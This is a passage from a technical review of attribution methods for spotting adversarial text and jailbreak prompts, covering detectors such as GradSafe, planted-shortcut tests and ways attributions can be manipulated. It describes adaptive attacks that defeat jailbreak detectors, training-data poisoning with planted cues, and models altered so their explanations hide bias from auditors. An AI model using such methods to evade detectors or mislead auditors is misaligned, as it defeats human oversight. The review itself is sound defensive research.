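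Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, wanted to compare their detector with TextShield but couldn't find TextShield's code. Their detector uses summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, of attention weights, gradients and word frequencies. Its median F1 score was 0.92 across four datasets. They call one of its inputs integrated gradients, but they calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, without following a path from a baseline. Because the detector combines several kinds of evidence, its overall score doesn't show how much the gradients contribute.

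TextShield also has a corrector, which replaces words with high plain-gradient scores with common synonyms and classifies the text again. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDb texts attacked by the program TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean texts from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### Masking the most salient tokens

A defense can also use gradient norms without deciding whether a text is an attack. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) masked the tokens whose gradients had the largest L2 norms, so that the classifier had to rely on the surrounding words. It also added random noise inside the network and combined the results of several runs. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three attack programs. The middle column is for the same system without masking at test time.

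| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary training | Noise only | Noise and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 11.3% | 50.1% | 65.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 8.1% | 51.0% | 77.5% |
| BERT, AG News | 43.9% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 51.1% | 76.1% | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement occurred without masking at test time. The extra benefit of masking varied a lot between attacks. For BERT on IMDb, masking raised accuracy from 34.9% to 56.4% against TextFooler, but only from 57.0% to 58.7% against PWWS.

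Moon and colleagues also tested masking tokens by gradient norm without the noise or the repeated sampling, and attacks succeeded 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the number of masked tokens. When they masked random tokens instead and averaged over 50 versions of the text, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. Choosing tokens by gradient norm allowed fewer successful attacks at every number of masks, though sometimes only slightly fewer. However, a single random masking gave lower attack success than gradient norms did, which they put down to randomness obstructing the attacker's search.

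So tokens with large gradient norms do seem worth hiding. The results measure accuracy, though, so they don't show how often the hidden tokens were the ones the attacker had changed.

### Prompts to large language models

A large language model that refuses harmful requests makes a decision somewhat like a classifier's. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Several jailbreak detectors use gradients, but not necessarily to score tokens.

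One of these, GradSafe, calculates the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to weights that are important for safety, then looks for a pattern that unsafe prompts share. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*. Unlike gradient-norm saliency, GradSafe assesses the prompt as a whole, so it can't show which words made it flag the prompt.

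Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, compared GradSafe with a much simpler method of their own. They add a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" to the start of the prompt, divide the logits by a temperature, and check how confident the model is about the first token of its reply. Low confidence suggests a jailbreak. The temperature reduces overconfidence, because some models are almost certain about that token whatever the prompt.

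Across four groups of attacks and six open models, GradSafe's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, averaging about 0.82. The confidence method did better in all 24 combinations of attack group and model, averaging about 0.89. The six models were versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all from 2023, so neither figure is a good guide to performance on current models. But the comparison suggests that a gradient-based detector should outperform one based on the model's own confidence before anyone credits the gradients.

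Chen, Xia and colleagues used saliency to investigate why their detection method worked, but the method itself does not use saliency. They found that in Vicuna 7B, the added instruction contributed more to the first token of the reply for ordinary prompts than for jailbreaks. This fits their explanation that a jailbreak makes the model rely less on the instruction.

Token scores are also harder to define for a model that writes whole paragraphs, because there is no single class to explain. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) measures how similar the model's response is to a target, which can be its original response or a property such as harmfulness. Its method, ConceptX, runs the model on versions of the prompt that keep different subsets of its "concepts". A concept's score is the average similarity when the concept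 is present minus the average when it is absent. This resembles a Shapley value but doesn't use the Shapley weights, so the scores needn't add up to the total change.

In ConceptX, a "concept" is a single word that carries meaning, such as a noun or a verb. TokenSHAP, the token-level method used for comparison, also scores words like "the" and "is", and deletes tokens to simulate their absence. ConceptX can instead replace a word with a neutral word or an antonym, which keeps the sentence grammatical.

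Amara and colleagues edited the words that ConceptX identified in jailbreak prompts, and the attacks' success rate fell from 46.3% to 24.2%. This worked better than editing the words TokenSHAP identified or paraphrasing the prompt, but not as well as some defences that add safety instructions. The result is evidence that ConceptX's scores find words that matter to a harmful response, but it doesn't show that they can tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Concept-level scores also seem likely to miss jailbreaks that use ciphers or strings of nonsense, which contain few meaningful words.

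Nguyen and colleagues describe two other detectors, which use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. JBShield flags an input when these states show signs of both harmful content and an attempted jailbreak. HiddenDetect measures how closely the states resemble those associated with refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of these methods with GradSafe's.

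In principle, hidden states should be at least as useful as attributions for detecting an attack, because a model's output depends on its input only through its hidden states, and an attribution compresses this computation into a few numbers. But attributions also suggest where in the text to look. An operator could therefore use hidden states to flag suspicious prompts and attributions to choose which words to check more closely. Both gradients and hidden states require access to the model's internals, so Chen, Xia and colleagues couldn't run GradSafe on ChatGPT, although they could get the token probabilities that their own method needs.

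### Unfamiliar attacks

The text detectors mostly did well against attack programs they hadn't been trained on, but those programs were similar. They replaced a few words with plausible substitutes, and some chose which words to replace by their effect on the output. A detector that has learned to flag inputs with a few unusually influential words should catch most such attacks, whichever program made them.

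In tests by Shen and colleagues, TextShield's F1 score fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 on two attacks that changed whole sentences. It was about 0.85 on an attack that replaced characters with similar-looking ones. The logit detector did worse than TextShield on all three attacks.

An attacker who knows about the detector is even harder to catch. Mosca and colleagues warn that their method could encourage attacks that don't depend on a few words. Chen, Xia and colleagues attacked their own confidence method with full access to the model and the detector, and the detector's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. When they built the attack on a different model and transferred it, the AUC was about 0.9. Attackers can target attributions in much the same way.

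### How many alarms are real?

Most of these studies used equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. In practice, attacks may be rare, and then even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and correctly passes 90% of clean texts, and 1% of texts are attacks. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are clean. The detector catches 90 of the attacks but also flags 990 clean texts. The share of alarms that are real is

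$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8.3\%$$

On balanced data, the same detector would be right in 90% of its alarms.

The logit detector's results are close to this example. In one test, it caught 95.2% of attacks and passed 89.5% of clean texts, so if 1% of texts were attacks, only about 8.4% of its alarms would be real. Mosca and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for uses where missing an attack would be disastrous. At the lowest threshold they report, the detector caught 98.4% of attacks but passed only 82.3% of clean texts, which would reduce the share of real alarms to 5.3%. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would have to pass about 99.1% of clean texts for half of its alarms to be real. F1 scores on balanced data are little help in judging whether a detector can do this. It would be more useful to report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags, say, one clean text in a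 thousand.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. They built a jailbreak detector for a system in which medical students talk to simulated patients. It scores the language of each message on qualities such as professionalism and doesn't use attributions. Of the messages that one version flagged, 91% were jailbreaks in cross-validation and 75% were in held-out conversations. Their figures imply that jailbreaks made up about half the messages in cross-validation and 61 of 281 in the held-out conversations. The detector missed more jailbreaks in the held-out conversations, but it flagged about the same proportion of ordinary messages in both tests, 8% to 9%. Most of the drop in precision came from the smaller share of jailbreaks.

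How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If a person must read every flagged text, twelve alarms for each real attack may be too many. An automatic response like TextShield's corrector needs no reviewers, but it can turn right answers into wrong ones. With BERT on IMDb, the corrector's losses on clean texts outweigh its gains against TextFooler unless attacks make up more than about 6% of texts. On AG News, where it does less harm to clean texts, the break-even point is about 1.3%. These calculations treat all errors as equally bad, but an operator might accept many small errors to prevent one serious one.

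### Cost

The logit method runs the classifier once for every word, so a 300-word review takes about 300 extra runs. TextShield needs far fewer runs. Shen and colleagues measured about 60 milliseconds for its detector on one graphics card, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT alone. That roughly triples the time per text, and the corrector adds about 20 to 30 milliseconds when needed.

One extra backward pass makes less difference to the total running time when a language model writes long replies. In Chen, Xia and colleagues' timing test, the model took 394 seconds to answer a set of ordinary prompts without a detector, 396 with the confidence method and 405 with GradSafe. It took 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, which runs the model on ten altered copies of each prompt.

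An operator can reduce computation by running a fast detector on every text and a slower one only on the texts the first flags. In the example with 1% attacks, the second detector would have to check about 11% of the texts. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 45% of the texts flagged by both would be attacks. But two detectors that look for a few decisive words are likely to make the same mistakes on short texts, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

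## Do these methods find tokens a model is known to rely on?

To check whether an attribution method is right, we need to know already which tokens the classifier relies on. We rarely do, because we can't read the words BERT uses from its 110 million weights. Some researchers compare attributions with the words that people consider important, but a classifier may reach the same answer from different words. Others remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes. This is closer to the definition of reliance, but it requires running the classifier on text with missing tokens, and it favors methods that compute their scores by removing tokens.

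Removal tests can also favour a method for irrelevant reasons. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a version in which a token's score sets the probability of keeping it. A method whose scores are higher on average keeps more of the text, so it can look more faithful without ranking the tokens any better.

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting a shortcut, a superficial cue that the model learns to use for its answer. They then know which tokens a good method should find.

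### Planting the shortcut

Bastings and colleagues did this with SST-2 sentences, IMDb film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to the vocabulary, which appeared nowhere in the original texts, and followed four steps:

1. Copy some of the training texts, insert the new tokens at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
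2. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut, to confirm that only the first classifier has learned it.
4. Run each attribution method on the first classifier and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token kind, "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In the token-in-context kind, these tokens decide the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair kind, both tokens are present and the first one decides the label. For the two-token kinds, they put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the classifier couldn't rely on that token alone. Real classifiers learn similar combinations. Bastings and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers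 that largely ignore a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

The classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the texts with shortcuts, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. The other words in these texts therefore couldn't predict the label, so the classifiers trained on mixed data must have used the shortcut. Planting the shortcut lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. Other words may still move the logit a little, but they hardly ever decide the class.

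### Which methods found it

The table gives each method's precision, the share of its top-scoring tokens that were planted. Only the top token counts for single-token shortcuts, and the top two count for the others. The ranges cover the three datasets. A random ranking would score 0.10 at best.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
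| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. A precision of 0.5 on these shortcuts typically means the method found one planted token and missed the other. For ordered pairs in IMDb reviews, finding both tokens required going about 50 tokens down the LSTM's ranking on average, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

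Gradient × input, by contrast, did better on the LSTM, where it always found the single token, than on BERT, where it found only 29% to 59% of them. Even in the LSTM, its precision fell to 0.35 for the harder token-in-context shortcut in IMDb reviews.

The mean gradient's failure on BERT may have a mathematical cause that Bastings and colleagues don't discuss. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, then subtracts the average of the resulting numbers and rescales them. Adding the same amount to every number in an embedding therefore can't affect the output. The mean gradient measures the effect of exactly that change, so if one takes gradients before this normalization, as is usual, the mean should be zero for every token apart from rounding errors. These errors would tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but with an arbitrary sign, so an important token could land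 at either end of the ranking. This fits the IMDb results, where the mean put the single planted token first in about 40% of reviews, yet the token's average rank was about 130, no better than chance. Similarly, gradient × input may fail on BERT because the rescaling largely cancels the effect of making an embedding longer.

The other methods' results also depended on their settings. The integrated gradients results for BERT in the table use the mask token as the baseline. With the padding token instead, precision ranged from 0.14 to 0.79. LIME's precision on BERT ranged from 0.44 to 0.91 with 100 samples and from 0.59 to 1.00 with 3,000.

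Gradient norms responded weakly to attacks in Manna and Sett's test, but they can be very good at finding the tokens that determine BERT's answer. The figures come from a single trained copy of each classifier, so we don't know how much they would vary between training runs.

### Tests that include SHAP

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, so their results don't show whether Shapley values or gradient norms find planted tokens more reliably. Later studies have included SHAP, but none repeats the Bastings protocol with both methods.

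*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted shortcuts in Yelp reviews and averaged SHAP values over 100 test reviews. When a single term always indicated the label, its average SHAP value for BERT's highest rating class was about 1.58. Weakening the shortcut to a strength of 0.8 lowered the value to about 0.53. This drop is encouraging, but an average doesn't measure how often SHAP ranked the shortcut first in an individual review.

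Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared more methods in *GECOBench*. They wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, changing only the gendered words, and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. A classifier that gets nearly all of them right must rely on at least some of the changed words. They measured the share of total attribution that fell on the changed words. Integrated gradients, LIME and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, did best.

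KernelSHAP wasn't among the best methods, but this may be only weak evidence about Shapley values. Wilming and colleagues used the Captum library's default settings, which sample only 25 subsets for KernelSHAP. Yang and colleagues had found that two runs with 25 subsets give almost unrelated rankings.

The same study shows that a method's performance can depend on how a classifier was trained. In the version of the task where all gendered words changed, four trained versions of BERT were between 98.7% and 99.8% accurate, but the attributions fell more on the gendered words when training had changed BERT's embeddings and not its attention layers. Wilming and colleagues explain the difference by gender biases from BERT's original training. The classifiers may have responded to different words, so the difference needn't be an error in the attributions. Only the changed words predict the label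 in this dataset, but a classifier may still use the others.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gradient norms and TokenSHAP on language models. They hid a sentence containing a password in a long, irrelevant text, asked the model for the password and checked that it answered correctly. They counted the tokens in the general instructions, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant, and calculated the share of attribution on those tokens. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

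| Method | 1,000 tokens of text | 4,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own method | 41.8% | 18.8% |

The paper concludes that existing methods collapse on long texts, but a longer text has more irrelevant tokens, and their small scores can add up to a large share of the total. When scores are averaged per token, TokenSHAP didn't become worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. The average relevant token got about 2.7 times the score of the average irrelevant one in texts of 1,000 tokens and 2.9 times in texts of 4,000. For gradient norms, the ratio fell from about 1.6 to 1.2.

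The test also doesn't show whether the password had the highest score, which Bastings and colleagues' measure would. Small scores on thousands of other words may not matter to an analyst looking for the deciding word, but they should concern an analyst comparing total attribution before and after an attack, because they could hide the change.

### Weaker cues and scattered evidence

A planted token like "#0" is unusually easy to find. It has no other meaning, it determines the label alone or with one other token, and swapping it for "#1" reverses the label. Sensitivity and contribution therefore identify the same token. In natural text, several words may support the same label, so changing any one of them has little effect.

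Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue, the names of actors in IMDb reviews. They assigned one actor to positive reviews and another to negative ones, and planted these names in 0.3% of the data used to train GPT-2 as a classifier. The model's accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1% with the original names but 54.3% with the "negative" actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the sentiment.

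To test the attribution methods, they took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into each. LIME separated the actor's name from the random names better than integrated gradients did. They didn't test SHAP or gradient norms. A third method, which they designed after studying how GPT-2 processes the names, did about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another. It needed one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

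In most film reviews, no single name or word decides the answer. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on such reviews. They compared the probability of the correct answer when they kept only the highest-scoring tokens with its probability when they removed only those tokens; a larger difference is better. On IMDb, plain gradients scored 0.06, worse than the 1.49 for randomly chosen tokens, while integrated gradients scored 11.12. Removing random tokens still left the correct answer with an average probability of about 84%, presumably because the remaining words expressed the same opinion.

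Scattered evidence can't be the only reason the gradients did poorly. On questions about a passage, where a few words usually contain the answer, the gradients scored −3.27, again below random choices (1.75) and far below integrated gradients (61.61). Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, which Hase and colleagues found especially disruptive for BERT. This makes the result weaker evidence than a test with a planted shortcut would provide, but it is still a reason not to assume that the gradient norm's success on BERT carries over to larger language models.

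An attack can also remove a cue, and attributions may be worse at showing this. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside GPT-2 instead of tokens. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They added a clause expressing sentiment to some sentences and deleted the only sentiment word from others. The attribution methods identified the features whose activity changed after an insertion with an AUC of 0.79. After a deletion, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

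This isn't surprising if one scores only the edited sentence, because a feature that is no longer active contributes nothing. The same applies to tokens, so if an attacker replaces "dreadful", one needs the clean text's attributions to show that the classifier relied on that word.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. The rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the effect of changing each feature at only 0.20 to 0.28. Part of this gap may arise because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and the two could depend on different features.

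### Preferences for positions and words

Attribution methods may also favour certain positions or words regardless of what the classifier has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested for this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, each with a random label. With nothing to learn, the classifiers performed at about chance level. If a method favours no position, its top-scoring token should appear equally often in each of the 20 positions.

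They measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs for each classifier. The table gives the results for BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on three sets of nonsense texts.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |
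| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six cases. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. It was also markedly biased towards particular punctuation marks in one set of texts, scoring 0.34 on BERT and 0.56 on ModernBERT, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for Partition SHAP. Two standard removal tests gave results near zero for all the methods, so they didn't reveal these biases.

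Kamp and colleagues take this as evidence of bias in the methods, since different methods gave different results for the same classifier. But even a classifier that has learned nothing useful produces an output, and that output may be more sensitive to some positions than others, so the gradient could be measuring its sensitivity accurately.

The preferences were mostly weaker on a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained the classifiers to recognise statements about causes, using texts made of three sentences in every possible order. Both classifiers had an F1 score above 0.98. The attributions for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence. For texts about causes, integrated gradients had the strongest preference on BERT and Partition SHAP had the strongest on ModernBERT, so the plain gradient isn't always the worst.

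A method's bias toward certain token positions can make an attribution shift too small or too large. If the method tends to give the first token the top score in both the clean and the attacked text, it will understate the change. This might be one reason why gradient rankings changed so little in Manna and Sett's test, although they didn't check. If an inserted word pushes later words into new positions, the same bias can change their scores even when the classifier treats them as it did before.

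When a method puts most of the weight on one word, the result is harder to interpret, because the concentration can come from the method or from the classifier. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and examined some of its mistakes. In some harmless comments it had labelled toxic, SHAP put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term, while integrated gradients spread the weight more widely. Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier relies too much on isolated words.

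That is plausible, but they looked at selected cases and didn't know which words the classifier relied on. Their printed examples also apply the two methods to different comments, SHAP to one full of insults and integrated gradients to a non-toxic one. A comment is non-toxic because it lacks certain words, so there may be no single word to highlight. Kamp and colleagues similarly found more function words and punctuation among the top tokens when a text contained no statement about causes.

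In contrast, *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that integrated gradients often focused on a few toxic keywords in a hate speech dataset and missed words that mattered because of their context. So we can't assume that SHAP is always more focused than integrated gradients. To find out whether the swear word caused a mistake, one could replace it with a mild word and see whether RoBERTa still labels the comment toxic.

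### Validating a method before using it

Comparing two texts is harder than explaining one, because the method has to be right about both. For BERT on SST-2, integrated gradients with the mask baseline ranked the single planted token first in 71% of texts. If its errors on a clean text and an attacked text were independent, it would be right on both only about half the time. Many apparent shifts and many apparent cases of no change would then be mistakes.

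An analyst should therefore test the method on a planted cue before interpreting a shift. The test requires training a copy of the classifier, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure, on data that includes the cue. The attribution settings and text lengths should match the real investigation. Gradient norms would have passed such a test on BERT and failed it on an LSTM, so a published result for a different kind of network is a poor substitute.

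The cue should resemble the suspected problem. If the analyst suspects that "online" has become a shortcut for technology news, an ordinary word that predicts the label 80% or 90% of the time is a better cue than a new symbol that always does. If the analyst suspects a combination of words, the cue should have two parts, because methods that worked on single tokens often didn't work on combinations.

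The analyst can then make pairs of texts for which the change in reliance is known. One text contains a neutral word, and the other has the planted cue in the same place. After confirming that the cue changes the copy's answer, the analyst checks whether the method gives the cue a high score and how much the other words' scores move. Swapping one neutral word for another shows how much the scores shift when nothing important has changed. Reversing the pair tests whether the method can detect removing a cue as well as adding one.

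A method that fails this test is unsuitable for the investigation, but passing doesn't guarantee that the method is right about the attacked classifier, which has different weights from the copy and may combine words in ways that the test with the planted cue didn't cover.

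## Can attributions be made to mislead?

A test with a planted cue shows how an attribution method performs when nobody is trying to distort its scores. Someone who is trying can mislead an analyst in three ways. A prediction-preserving attack edits an input so that its attributions change but the predicted class doesn't, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the classifier now relies on different words. An explanation-preserving attack changes the predicted class but leaves the attributions looking normal, so the analyst misses a real change. The people who build a classifier can also alter it so that its attributions mislead even on unedited texts.

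### Changed attributions, same answer

The early results are about images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou changed photographs in ways a person couldn't see. The predicted class stayed the same, but the highest attribution scores moved to other parts of the picture. This worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on.

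In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce attributions of their choice. They gave a picture of a dog the attributions of a picture of a cat, and in another case they made the attributions spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They succeeded with six attribution methods and four networks. No image changed class, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

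False alarms can occur without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to handwritten digits. The noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but sometimes greatly changed LIME's explanations.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the problem for gradients geometrically. On a map, the steepest direction is at right angles to the contour line. Where the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the steepest direction a long way, although the height stays the same. The inputs that give a network the same output form a similar surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If $n(x)$ is the gradient's direction at input $x$, then for two nearby inputs on the surface

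$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x')$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance along the surface. Their remedy is to calculate the gradient on a copy of the network with smoother units, which bends less. This largely restored the original attributions, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. But the scores then describe the smoothed copy, not the classifier that gave the answer.

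An attacker can't change a word by an invisible amount, so these results don't carry over directly to text. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) showed that small edits to a text can still change its attributions substantially without changing the label.

How often this happens depends on how you measure the change. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier, using tweets and descriptions of medical symptoms. An attack succeeded if it left the predicted class unchanged and reduced the similarity between the explanation's old and new word lists to a set threshold. They tested 50 texts for each combination of similarity measure, threshold and dataset. They also recalculated the results with partial credit for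 synonyms, because the standard measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated. The table gives success rates at a threshold of 50%, before and after this adjustment.

| Similarity measure | Tweets | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index (share of words in both lists) | 88%, then 0% | 98%, then 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (how far words move) | 83%, then 2% | 92%, then 0% |
| Kendall's tau | 100%, then 86% | 100%, then 96% |
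| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.5 | 40%, then 40% | 24%, then 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, parameter 0.9 | 7%, then 0% | 8%, then 0% |

So the same method can look almost completely unstable or fairly stable. Burger and colleagues attribute the Kendall's tau figures mostly to LIME's random variation, which this measure is sensitive enough to detect. Their formula probably contributes too. As printed, it counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so moving the last word to the top would change every position. The rank correlation that Manna and Sett used counts reversed pairs and would fall much less, so this result isn't a reason to reject that correlation.

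Giving credit for synonyms can also make a successful attack harder to diagnose. Attackers usually replace words with synonyms, so a measure that treats the old and new words as nearly the same may hide the one change that made the attack succeed.

### Models altered by their owners

Wang and colleagues attacked gradients by altering a BERT sentiment classifier instead of the text. Its gradients then emphasised either the first word or function words such as "the" and "of". The altered classifier gave the same answer as the original on 99% of sentences, and its accuracy was 92.2% to 92.8%, compared with 92.7% before. The table shows how often each method gave the first word of a sentence the highest score. "Gradient" in the table means the absolute value of gradient times input.

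| Method | Original | Altered | Stronger alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Gradient norms were misleading too. Wang and colleagues ran HotFlip by replacing the token with the largest gradient norm. On the original classifier, a single replacement changed the answer in 31.7% of sentences. On the altered classifier, HotFlip typically replaced the first word first, without changing the answer, and about the same share of sentences needed two replacements.

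A function's slope can be large even when its output hardly changes. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 10. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path, so most of these ripples cancel out, which is probably why it resisted the weaker alteration.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a more general reason. A classifier's outputs on realistic inputs don't determine its gradients in directions that lead away from those inputs. For a text classifier, the outputs on real texts don't determine the gradient in any direction, because word embeddings are separate points with no words in between.

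Such an alteration can hide a bias. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which gender was a strong clue. Gradients gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more weight than the average token before the alteration and 56% less afterwards. An alteration that makes gradients emphasise the first word would also hide shifts in attribution between clean and attacked texts, as a method's own position bias can.

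Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP don't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect them. But a classifier can mislead these methods by treating the artificial inputs they rely on differently from real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with tables of data about people. One classifier predicted reoffending from race alone for real inputs and from irrelevant features for artificial ones. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for everyone in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race first for 84% of people when the classifier used one irrelevant feature, and for 67% when it used two. Slack and colleagues suggest that SHAP was harder to fool because completeness forces it to distribute the whole prediction among the features.

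Fooling SHAP also changed the classifiers' behaviour more than fooling LIME did. Across three datasets, the versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the originals on every test case, while those built to fool SHAP matched them on only 75% to 91% of cases.

Slack and colleagues didn't test text classifiers, but one could probably do the same, because a text full of mask tokens is easy to recognise as artificial. Sarpong and Commey recommend using only realistic artificial inputs, which would be harder to recognise. For text, this means filling gaps with plausible words, so the scores depend partly on which words tend to occur together.

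Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the reoffending experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product identified race more reliably than either method alone. But they used classifiers built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs one built to fool the product. The product would also miss race if either score for it were zero, as in one of Slack and colleagues' examples, where the alteration changed LIME's score from −0.42 to 0.

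Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, but leave open whether one model could make them all give misleading attributions. This risk matters more to auditors and people who use a classifier somebody else trained than to owners who trained their own.

### A changed answer with normal attributions

An attack that preserves explanations can evade a detector that looks for unusual attributions. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes one such attack, ADV², which gives a misclassified image attributions like those of the original. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for time series such as heart recordings. It also reports that attacks aimed only at the prediction usually changed the explanation noticeably, so attributions may still reveal attacks that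 aren't designed to preserve them.

Completeness makes it harder, but not impossible, to hide a change in what the classifier relies on. If the analyst explains the same class for both texts, the total has to change, but the attacker may be able to spread the change over many words. A fall of 10.91, as in the "tough trash" review, would be only 0.11 per word if spread evenly over 100 words, which might not change the ranking much. If the analyst explains each text for its own predicted class, even the totals can match. Gradient norms have no meaningful total to check.

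Most earlier guarantees of robust attributions covered prediction-preserving attacks. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), for example, assumes an attacker who distorts the explanation without changing the predicted class. Wang and Jia (2026) say that *EnsembleSHAP* provides the first guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks.

### EnsembleSHAP

The guarantee applies to a classifier that votes over many copies of a text. Each copy keeps $k$ of the text's $d$ words, chosen at random, and masks the rest. A base classifier, such as BERT, classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the output. In their main tests on text classification, Wang and Jia kept 20% of the words, used 1,000 copies, and trained BERT on masked texts. Such a classifier is harder to attack because altering a word affects only the votes from copies that keep it.

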